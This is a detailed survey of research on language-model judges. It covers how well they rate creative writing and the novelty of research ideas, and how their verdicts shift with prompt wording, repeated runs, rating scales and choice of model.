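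| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between human and machine stories, rating the machine stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. The language model judge rated machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of them it gave every machine story a perfect 5.

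Comparing significance exaggerates the contrast between people and the judge. On overall creativity, people rated the machine stories 0.11 points higher and the judge rated them 0.10 higher. The judge's difference is significant because its scores hardly varied. On novelty, though, the judge's gap of 0.70 is far larger than people's 0.15, and noise in the human ratings can't explain that. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so the result shows a preference for machine-written text in general.

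The judge's scores for human stories also agreed poorly with people's ratings. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge tended to give higher novelty scores to stories whose wording was more predictable to the model itself, which is the opposite of what one would expect. That may partly be because machine stories are more predictable and also score higher.

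These results come from one judge, an open model from 2024, and an average of only 2.2 human ratings per story. Of the participants, 91% were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read one in Italian was reading a machine's wording, which could have hidden some of the differences between the sources.

### How much readers agree about originality

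*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how hard such ratings are to predict. It compared stories that models wrote from complete instructions with stories they wrote from instructions given one at a time. In a small check, one person and an LLM judge each compared the two stories in 30 pairs, with ties allowed. They agreed on which story followed the instructions better in 19 pairs (63%), but on which was better creative writing in only 12 (40%). The weighted kappas were 0.54 for instruction following and 0.08 for creative writing.

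Thirty pairs are too few to establish that creative quality is harder to judge, because the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78% and the second from 25% to 58%. Inconsistency doesn't seem to be the main problem, since the judge kept the same verdict on creative quality in 83% of pairs when the stories swapped places. Only one person read each pair, so the 40% can't be compared with how often two people would agree.

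To measure agreement between people, a separate part of the study had three readers each score the same 100 stories from 1 to 5. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.20 for structure and 0.04, barely above chance, for originality. The rank correlation between the readers' average scores and the automated scores, which came mostly from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, was 0.63 for structure and 0.44 for originality.

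A judge can predict readers' average ratings even when the readers hardly agree with one another. Alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but strictness doesn't change the order of the averages if everyone rates every story. The stories also came from six small models that differed widely in ability, which makes it easier to get the order roughly right. Even so, these results are much better than Llama 3.3's, and they come from much newer judges.

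The low agreement also makes the tau of 0.01 for surprise harder to interpret. Suppose that readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues agreed about surprise as little as these three did about originality. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large crowd would then have a correlation of only about 0.28 with an average of 2.2 ratings, because √(2.2 × 0.036 / (1 + 1.2 × 0.036)) ≈ 0.28. Llama's surprise scores did not predict these ratings, but we can't tell from the data how closely they match what readers in general would find surprising.

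### Why the results can all be true

Much of the apparent conflict may come from how the question is asked. LitBench requires the judge to choose between two stories, whereas stories scored separately can tie. Llama 3.3's scores were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to reflect differences that a direct comparison might have revealed. No one has tested this explanation by having the same judge both score and compare the same stories.

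Who wrote the texts also matters. Both stories in a LitBench pair come from people, so a judge's bias towards machine-written prose would rarely affect the result, but it can decide the outcome when one story is by a person and the other by a model. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that a widely used method of scoring stories was 94% accurate when both stories came from language models, and 54% accurate when only one did.

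Judges don't always favor machine-written work, however. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had a judge score 150 human plots and 150 machine-written ones for setup, logic, development and originality. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the machine-written ones 2.02. The human plots included summaries of films, which have probably been revised more than a typical Reddit post. The judge also used a more detailed rubric, and its scores were not near the top of the scale.

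A story can be novel in its plot as well as its phrasing, and a reader's surprise often depends on the plot. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winner often had an unexpected twist or a good punchline. A twist can be written in ordinary words, so GPT-5 could miss it even while correctly marking every fresh metaphor. A judge that is good at finding striking phrases may therefore be bad at rating surprise.

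Finally, the readers were different. Professional writers who examined passages phrase by phrase found human prose clearly more creative, while mostly lay readers who scored whole stories found little difference. Expertise may explain this, but so may the human texts, since the professionals read published *New Yorker* fiction and the lay readers read posts from a hobby forum. Expert readers might also find little difference between a forum post and a story by GPT-5.2.

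### Judges fitted to one reader

If readers disagree this much, a judge could try to predict one reader's preferences instead of the average. The first difficulty is learning what that reader likes. *SlopBench* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that used the votes of 115 people on chatbot answers to rank models separately for each person. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with one estimation method and 0.43 with another. Both methods used the same votes, so much of what looks like personal taste may come from the choice of method.

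*PREFINE* (2025) trained a small Llama 3 model to predict a reader's verdict on a story from that reader's earlier verdicts. On one dataset of personal story preferences, the model was right only 63.3% of the time, though this was better than guessing and better than the other models tested, including GPT-4o.

Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, report larger gains. Their data consist of 48 stories on which three experts answered yes/no questions, such as whether the story avoids clichés. The experts also explained their answers. The method has two steps:

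1. A model predicts an expert's answer twice, once knowing only which expert it is and once after reading that expert's explanation. The difference between the two predictions is called the curiosity score.
2. A second model receives the story, the question and the curiosity score, and predicts yes or no.

Across four model sizes, the new method's agreement with the individual expert, measured by kappa, was between 0.36 and 0.43, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for ordinary training on the same data. GPT-5, given one example of the expert's judgement, did worse than the new method on most measures.

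The curiosity score depends on an explanation that the expert wrote to justify the answer the judge has to predict. A new story has no such explanation, and Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues don't make clear what they used instead during testing. If they used the real explanations, the judge had a strong hint that the ordinary model lacked. They also say they split the 720 answers to balance yes and no, but don't mention keeping all the answers about a story on the same side. The judge may therefore have trained on other answers about the stories it was tested on, and its accuracy could be much lower on a story the expert has never discussed.

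## Judging the novelty of research ideas

To judge whether a research idea is novel, a reviewer has to know the earlier literature and decide whether the idea differs from it enough to matter. Experts disagree about what has been done before and about how much difference is enough.

*Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the same submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Two reviewers agreed about a submission's novelty 62.8% of the time. On one submission, half the reviewers judged whether the method was new, the other half judged whether the application was new, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. On a paper about protein design, reviewers who knew the field's history recognised techniques that others thought were new. More reading could settle the disagreement about protein design, but not the one over which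 kind of novelty to judge.

Early results for LLM judges were poor. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write and review ideas for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* The best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with one another only about 56% of the time, which limited how well any judge could score. The judges were 2024 models and assessed overall quality rather than novelty, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

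### A test built from reviewers' remarks

In October 2026, Sternlicht and colleagues published a much more detailed test. They took their labels from the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. These reviews appeared about two months after the submission deadline. The judges' training data ended before that deadline, so it could not have included the reviewers' verdicts.

Claude Opus 4.6 searched the reviews for remarks that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of the remarks without seeing how the model had classified them, and agreed with 47 of the classifications. The researchers then kept only clear cases:

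- A "novel" idea came from an accepted paper with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. Most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it.
- A "less novel" idea came from a rejected paper with a rating in the bottom tenth. Most of its reviewers disputed its originality and none praised it.

This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges read only the abstracts, from which the researchers had removed experimental results because an untested idea has none. Pairing each novel idea with a less novel one from the same research area gave 154 human-only pairs.

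For a second set of 154 pairs, the researchers kept the novel ideas but replaced the others with abstracts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model the name of the research area and told it to generate a novel idea. It couldn't search the literature or revise its first attempt.

The labels are weak because no reviewer had assessed these generated ideas. The researchers assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated paper it was paired with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. These included 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest pairwise judge, had got wrong, where the assumption was most likely to fail. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and found none of the generated ideas novel.

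Thirty pairs and one expert can't validate every label, and the professor may have recognised the style of machine-written abstracts. Still, the result makes it unlikely that wrong labels explain most of the judges' errors.

Both sets are easier than ordinary use in one respect. The novel ideas all come from papers that reviewers rated highly overall, so a judge could score well just by recognising strong papers. Choosing between two decent ideas from the same source would probably be harder.

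### One sentence in the prompt

The researchers used six models as judges and changed one part of the setup at a time. Their reference prompt defines novelty and warns against giving credit for haphazard combinations of existing methods. One alternative gives no definition, but tells the judge that reviewers for a top conference found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asks which idea they found novel. Another doesn't mention the reviewers and just asks which idea is novel.

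The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right, with ties counted as failures.

| Judge | Human-only: reference | Human-only: with reviewers | Human-only: without reviewers | Human and generated: reference | Human and generated: with reviewers | Human and generated: without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 75 | 69 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 75 | 68 | 63 | 92 | 58 |
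| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 79 | 58 | 86 | 100 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 86 | 73 | 63 | 79 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 84 | 79 | 76 | 82 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 83 | 76 | 78 | 94 | 41 |

On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time when the prompt mentioned reviewers and 40.9% when it didn't.

This shows that the judge is unstable even if many of the labels are wrong. When two prompts produce the same verdict on a pair, both verdicts are right or both are wrong, so that pair adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. A difference of 52.6 points therefore requires different verdicts on at least 52.6% of the pairs, and the prompts produced different verdicts on 55.8% (86 of 154). At most one verdict on each of those 86 pairs can be right. Better labels might change which prompt looks more accurate, but they wouldn't change how often the verdicts differ.

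The prompts arguably set different tasks, since the judge predicts reviewers' opinions under one and gives its own view under the other. Mentioning reviewers may also have made the task easier. Only one idea in each of these pairs had ever been reviewed, so a judge could succeed by spotting the real conference paper. That would explain why Opus 4.6 got every pair right, and why every judge here did better when the prompt mentioned reviewers than with the reference prompt, while the mention made little difference on human-only pairs.

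It can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 60% when a third version of the prompt kept the reviewers but asked which idea they had found *more* novel. Differences in writing style don't explain the swings either. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores grew to 68 points.

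Leaving out the reviewers lowered Opus 4.6's score by 21 points on human-only pairs and GPT-5.4's by only 7. With generated ideas, Opus 4.6's score fell by 27 points and GPT-5.4's by 53. A developer who had tested the judges only on human papers would therefore have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.4 was steadier.

A prompt change that helps one judge can hurt another. In pointwise judging, deleting the reference prompt's warnings, including the one about haphazard combinations, raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on human ideas by 10.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel". In pairwise judging, the same deletion hurt every judge when generated ideas were involved. Generated ideas may often combine familiar parts, and a judge without the warnings is more likely to credit such combinations as new.

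The prompt can also affect a comparison of two idea-generating systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with its own, Opus 4.5 won 38% of pairs under the reference prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers. Ties count against Opus 4.5 in these figures, so the 38% doesn't mean that Sonnet's ideas won most of the time. But if a researcher published only one of the two figures, readers' impressions would depend heavily on which one it was. The GPT judges were much steadier on this task, and their win rates moved by 7 points or less.

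### Ties and what counts as chance

In this study, a tie means a judge's six forced choices split three to three. Under the reference prompt, tie rates for human-only pairs ranged from 0.6% for Opus 4.6 to 12.3% for Sonnet 4.5. For pairs with generated ideas, they ranged from 2.6% for GPT-5.2 to 35.1% for Sonnet 4.5.

These tie rates also depend on the prompt. Opus 4.6 tied on 35.7% of human-only pairs when the researchers asked only which idea was novel. Sonnet 4.5 tied on 57.8% of the pairs with generated ideas when the researchers removed the definition of novelty from the reference prompt. Using fewer calls also raised Opus 4.5's tie rate on those pairs, from 18.2% with three calls in each order to 33.1% with one.

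A judge's measured accuracy depends on how ties are scored. On the pairs with generated ideas, Sonnet 4.5 was right 39.6% of the time if ties count as failures, 57.1% if they earn half credit, and 61.0% if they are left out. Even the lowest figure is above chance. When ties count as failures, chance is 34% rather than 50%, because a judge that guessed at random on each of its six calls would tie on 31% of pairs.

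GPT-5.4 scored 40.9% for a different reason. It tied on only 9.7% of pairs, so it was fairly consistent, and it chose the generated idea on about half of all pairs. More calls with the same prompt would therefore have done little to correct its errors.

### Searching the literature and reasoning for longer

Adding the five retrieved abstracts for each idea helped some judges and not others. On pairs with generated ideas, Opus 4.5 gained about 16 points and GPT-5.4 lost about 5.

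When GPT-5.4 judged human and generated ideas pointwise, retrieval turned 22 of its correct verdicts into wrong ones. Its macro-F1 still rose slightly, from 70.5 to 72.5, so retrieval must have corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong, or more.

The researchers also found that if one retrieved paper shared the idea's main topic, the judge treated the rest of the idea as a minor extension, even when reviewers had praised that part. The retrieval prompt defines novelty in relation to the papers provided, which may encourage both this mistake and the two described earlier (dismissing a new combination and trusting five abstracts to represent the whole literature).

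Better searching didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited searches and a very large reasoning budget, reached a macro-F1 of 78, which was 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. However, to avoid finding early versions of the submissions themselves, both searches excluded papers from the last six months or so before the deadline. That is a long time in machine learning, and a human reviewer could have cited those papers.

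More reasoning made little difference. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered a judge's score by at most 7 points, and it raised GPT-5.4's score in pointwise judging by about 6.

Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than a plain prompt. The checker in AI-Scientist, a system that automates research, searches an academic database for up to ten rounds before giving a verdict. Idea Novelty Checker collects papers, filters and reranks them, and compares the idea with the top ten. The table shows results with Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, and the cost of judging the roughly 300 ideas in each set.

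| Method | Human-only: macro-F1 | Cost | Human and generated: macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, low reasoning effort | 73.9 | $2.43 | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| Reference prompt | 80.6 | $13.67 | 88.9 | $14.74 |
| AI-Scientist checker | 65.2 | $77.91 | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56.0 | $30.11 | 64.2 | $30.66 |

With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, AI-Scientist's checker was poor at recognising novel ideas, while Idea Novelty Checker was poor at recognising ideas that weren't novel. Because both used the same model, the verdict depended heavily on the procedure around it. Four of the six researchers had helped build Idea Novelty Checker, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

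### Judges that never call an idea old

The benchmark in *Is this Idea Novel?* grades novelty on five levels instead of two. It contains 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still scored novelty separately. The researchers kept only submissions whose novelty scores differed by at most one point, averaged the scores and sorted the averages into the five levels. Seven models rated 277 of the ideas from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"), with about 25 related papers available for each idea.

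GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, but picking one of the five levels at random would score about 18.5 on the same ideas. Most ratings were 3 or 4, and no model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas at the lowest level. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, while answering 3 every time would be off by only 0.86.

The labels may explain some of this. Reviewers had never seen the five-level scale that the models used, and their original scores combined novelty with significance. The lowest level means that every aspect of the idea already exists in earlier work, which would be a harsh judgment of almost any conference paper. A model could reasonably give a 2 or 3 to an idea that reviewers had scored at the bottom of their own scale.

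The models' explanations were much better than their ratings. GPT-5's explanations covered 90% of the points reviewers made about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. They also made many other points that the model's sources supported. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the rating beside it is right. The judge may list the same strengths and weaknesses as an expert but weigh them differently.

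### Research questions that impress judges and not experts

A complete research idea includes a method, and doubts about whether the method would work can affect judgments of the idea's novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) avoids this by testing only research questions. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. A language model reconstructed each question from a paper's contributions and the gaps it identified in earlier work. Other models read the earlier work and wrote five questions of their own.

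In 50 cases, two domain experts and two LLM judges decided whether the authors' question or GPT-5.5's best one was less obvious, with ties allowed. One expert chose the authors' question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% and 52% of cases, respectively.

The published agreement figures look dramatic, but two raters with opposite leanings would seldom agree by chance. The totals for each rater are enough to calculate kappa:

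| Raters | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| The two judges | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |

Apart from the overall lean towards one source, the judges' verdicts were almost unrelated to the experts', rather than opposed to them. The experts didn't agree much with each other either. Their 60% agreement, measured on 50 cases, is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so it can't be distinguished from the judges' 52%.

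The comparison also favored the generated questions because it set the highest of their five scores against the score of a single author-written question. If all six questions were equally good and the judge scored them at random, the highest-scoring of the five would win five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% therefore needn't reflect any preference for generated questions.

The same effect may explain why side-by-side scoring favoured them so strongly across the whole benchmark. When Gemini judged each question separately, GPT-5.5 won on non-obviousness 44.5% of the time and tied 48.4% of the time. When Gemini saw all the questions together, ties fell to 12.4% and the win rate rose to 79.3%.

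The result still counts against the judges. If their scores had tracked what experts find non-obvious, picking the best of five should have produced strong questions, yet both experts usually preferred the authors' question. The experts may have recognised some of the authors' questions, since the papers were among the most cited in their fields. But the reason they gave was that many of the generated questions were too narrow.

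A narrow question, such as whether one earlier paper's method still works on a second dataset, stays close to that paper. A broader question would be what kinds of data make all methods of that type fail. The narrow question points to a real gap, so a judge that looks for gaps may reward it, but the experts saw it as a small adjustment to existing work.

Measuring the similarity between each question and its background papers didn't reveal the narrowness of GPT-5.5's questions. The authors' own questions were closer to the papers by that measure. Asking the judges directly how tightly a question was bound to its source worked better. Gemini rated even the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions as narrower than the authors' in 61% of cases and broader in only 7%, although this time choosing the best of five favoured GPT-5.5. The judges could recognise narrowness but didn't count it against a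 question when they scored novelty.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that the experts' sense of non-obviousness closely follows breadth. On the 50 cases, the judges' choice of the broader question matched the first expert's choice of the less obvious one 72% to 76% of the time. But the judges and this expert both usually chose the authors' question, so they would have matched 66% to 71% of the time by chance. Agreement with the second expert was slightly below chance. Narrowness is a plausible complaint, but these numbers don't establish that it determined the experts' verdicts in individual cases.

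A second experiment gives better evidence about the judges. The researchers removed some restrictions from the prompt that generated the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions became about as broad as the authors'. As a judge, Gemini then scored the new questions lower, down from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. On 50 new cases, both experts still preferred the authors' questions more often than not. The experts agreed with each other 54% of the time and with the judges 30% to 40%, while the judges agreed with each other 62%.

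### More favourable results

Afzal and colleagues report much better agreement for a method that compares a full paper with earlier work. The method has several steps:

1. It collects the papers that a submission cites and searches for related papers that it doesn't cite.
2. It ranks them and keeps the 20 most relevant.
3. GPT-4.1 extracts each paper's methods, problems, results and claims of novelty, then maps how the papers relate to one another.
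4. GPT-4.1 checks each of the submission's claims against that map and writes a short assessment.

On 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, the assessment reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. The assessment had some advantages over the judges in the other studies, because it was based on much more than an abstract, including the sentences explaining how each submission differs from earlier papers, and it evaluated finished work rather than ideas.

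The way the researchers measured agreement may also have raised it. GPT-4.1 turned the reviewers' comments into the reference summaries, wrote the assessments, and then decided whether the two matched. Any habit in how GPT-4.1 describes novelty could make the summaries and assessments look more alike. The prompt, which the researchers designed after studying reviews of the same 182 papers, raised agreement from 24.7% to 71.5%, far more than any other part of the method. Nobody has tested how much of that gain would hold on new papers.

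Three PhD students also compared the system's assessments with those of human reviewers side by side. They preferred the system's in 36% of comparisons and called a tie in 41%. This is good evidence that the assessments are useful to read, but a well-argued assessment can still reach the wrong conclusion. When the system disagreed with the reviewer, it was usually too generous. It was more positive in 16.3% of cases and more negative in 3.0%.

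The highest figures come from *Distill, Debate, Discover*, which introduced InsightAgents, a system that generates research proposals. Its judges did not contradict the two human researchers in 90% to 93% of comparisons, but matched them exactly in only 64% to 65%. Ties account for the difference. These figures combine novelty with four other criteria.

On novelty alone, judges matched people exactly in 73% to 78% of cases. This is higher than any agreement in RQ-Bench, but every comparison was between a proposal from InsightAgents and one from an older system. Neither researcher preferred the older system on novelty in more than 7% of comparisons, so a rule that always chose InsightAgents would avoid contradicting them at least 93% of the time. The rule would also match one researcher exactly at least 76% of the time, because that researcher called ties in no more than 17% of comparisons.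 A judge could therefore reach these figures without being able to tell which of two InsightAgents proposals was more novel.

The sample was also small, with only 30 novelty comparisons drawn from ten topics. Such a check is useful to someone building an idea generator, who needs to know whether the judge ranks systems roughly correctly. On these ten topics the judge did, since people also ranked InsightAgents first for novelty. The check is much weaker evidence that the judge could pick the best idea from a single system's output or rank two systems of similar quality.

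This lopsidedness helps explain why a judge can look good in the paper that introduces a system and poor in an independent test. The builders compare their system with weaker ones, on topics their annotators know, and a clear difference between systems produces high agreement. An easy comparison doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Sternlicht and colleagues also compared ideas from opposite extremes, and their judges still failed often.

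### Choosing between safety proposals

Models also have trouble predicting which research proposals experts prefer when the comparison isn't limited to novelty. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers estimated that people would match 77%.

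With so few pairs, a judge that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is at the edge of the range expected from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. They scored near chance, except for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below it.

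## Random variation and sensitivity to wording

A wrong verdict can be a random error, which disappears when the model judges the same pair again, or a systematic error, which recurs every time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the random error.

Suppose a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability 0.7 on each run. Two runs give the same verdict with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. With five runs, A wins the majority about 84% of the time, and two sets of five runs give the same majority verdict about 73% of the time.

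The extra runs make the verdict on this pair more consistent. They raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 84% if people prefer A, but lower it from 30% to 16% if people prefer B. Across a whole test, majority voting raises accuracy on pairs where the judge usually picks the response people prefer and lowers it on pairs where the judge usually picks the other one.

Averaging reduces only the errors that come from what the researcher varies. Averaging repeated runs of one prompt on one judge reduces random variation in the output, but not bias from the prompt's wording or from the judge itself. To reduce the effect of wording, a researcher has to average over several wordings, and this fails if they all bias the judge in the same direction.

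### Repeating the same call

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely candidate.

In an early test of repeatability, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles repeatedly. Its ratings of the same summary agreed with one another less (alpha 0.587) than the ratings of different human experts did (alpha 0.659).

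Assessments of creative work were even less reliable. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet assess 20 solutions to practical problems three times each, and its assessments were consistent on only 8. On 5 of those 8, it was wrong every time. With only 20 solutions, the true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical output from a model run on a company's servers. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, and the rounding can depend on how a busy server groups its work. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran their judges at temperature zero but still called each one twice for every order of the answers to reduce the remaining randomness.

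Some judges give the same verdict so consistently that extra runs barely improve their accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes over repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, the small model Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% of pairs to 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five.

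A formula that treats the runs as independent would predict a large gain for a better judge. One that is right 80% of the time on every pair would reach 94% with five votes. But real judges find some pairs easy and get others wrong again and again. Yang and colleagues measured this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors on different runs are independent and 1 if the runs are always right or wrong together. For a judge with average accuracy *p*, two runs give the same verdict with probability

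1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ).

On LLMBar, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts on the same pair (ρ) was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B must therefore have repeated its verdict at least about 97% of the time, even though it was wrong on most pairs. For the stronger MiniMax models, ρ was about 0.7. The formula that assumes independent verdicts typically misestimated the accuracy of voting on this test by 7.8 points, and accounting for the correlation reduced the error to 0.8 points.

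### Consistent scores that people disagree with

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) compared two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human judges on 300 short responses covering facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored every response from 0 to 100. Each model, running on local hardware, scored every response three times with a fixed rubric.

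| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the mean human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the mean human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the mean human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more consistent judge but less accurate. Its three scores for a response typically varied by less than a point, so averaging more runs would hardly have reduced its 28-point error.

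A developer who knew that Llama scored 23 points too high on average could correct that part of the error by subtracting 23 from every score, but the correlation would still be 0.28. The remaining error varies between responses but stays the same from run to run, so neither subtracting a constant nor repeating the runs removes it.

Disagreement among people can't explain the low correlations. Ratings from any two of the nine raters correlated at 0.97 on average, which implies that one person's ratings would correlate at about 0.98 with the mean of the other eight. That is far more agreement than in most studies of preference or novelty. One likely reason is that the responses came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and many of its mistakes were probably obvious.

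Both judges are also small and old, so the correlations are weak evidence about a leading model of late 2026. The study does show that repeatability alone is not evidence of accuracy. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, and the next section describes judges that come close to doing this.

### Rating scales and the order of questions

Even when the text and the judge stay the same, changing the scale can change how well the scores match people's. Stureborg and colleagues tried several scales with GPT-4 and measured how closely its ordering of the summaries matched the experts' (Kendall's tau, averaged over four criteria):

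| Scale | One score, temperature zero | Mean of ten scores, temperature one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Averaging helped on the five-point scale, probably because it separated summaries that would otherwise have received the same whole-number score. On the ten-point scale, one score at temperature zero did better than the average of ten. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of runs, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

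A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the additional scores. On the 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 and strongly favoured round numbers such as 90 and 95.

When a model gives several scores in one reply, it may partly copy earlier scores into later ones. GPT-4o-mini's near-identical scores for originality and cleverness raised this suspicion, and two other results strengthen it. When GPT-4 rated a summary's coherence and then its factual consistency, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the experts. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings also matched the experts' slightly better when it gave them first (0.40) than when it gave them last of four (0.37). A developer who wants separate scores for novelty and quality should therefore ask for them in separate calls.

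### The wording of the question

Two prompts that look equivalent to a person can give opposite results. Lu and colleagues asked a language model judge whether a solution to a practical problem was conventional, then whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the paired verdicts contradicted each other, meaning the judge gave the same answer to both questions. The change in wording also shifted the judge's overall tendency to call solutions conventional or unconventional.

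Some of those contradictions might have appeared without any change in wording, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent even when the prompt stayed the same. To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to run each version of the prompt several times and check whether verdicts differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

Random variation is much less likely to explain the 52.6-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores under two novelty prompts, because each of those verdicts combined six calls.

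### Changing the judge or its version

A new judge can change the results even if the responses and the prompt stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges from two model families, plus two outside models for comparison. No judge was best on every test:

| Test | Best judge | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | GLM-5.1, 90.0% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM, general answers | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
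| Chatbot Arena votes | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% | 62.5% | 68.8% |

A Qwen3 model about 19 times larger than the smallest one scored more than 21 points higher on LLMBar but no higher on PandaLM. The 74.2% on Chatbot Arena is well above the best result in the *JudgeProfile* study.

Updates within a model family made less difference. Across four successive MiniMax releases, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. These results give no clear evidence that newer versions are worse judges.

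Two versions of a model that are equally accurate aren't necessarily interchangeable as judges. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 30% of them, because they may make their mistakes on different pairs. A developer who scores an old product with one version and a new product with the next can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the judge. Scoring both products again with the same version avoids the problem, if the company still offers that version.

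### Preferences that go in circles

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its preferences are intransitive, and no ranking of the three can match all its choices.

Chance alone can produce such a circle. Three comparisons with two possible outcomes each have eight possible patterns, and two of them are circles, so a judge that picked each winner at random would produce a circle 25% of the time. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is close to chance. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% when the three chat models being compared differed clearly in ability and 8% when they were similar.

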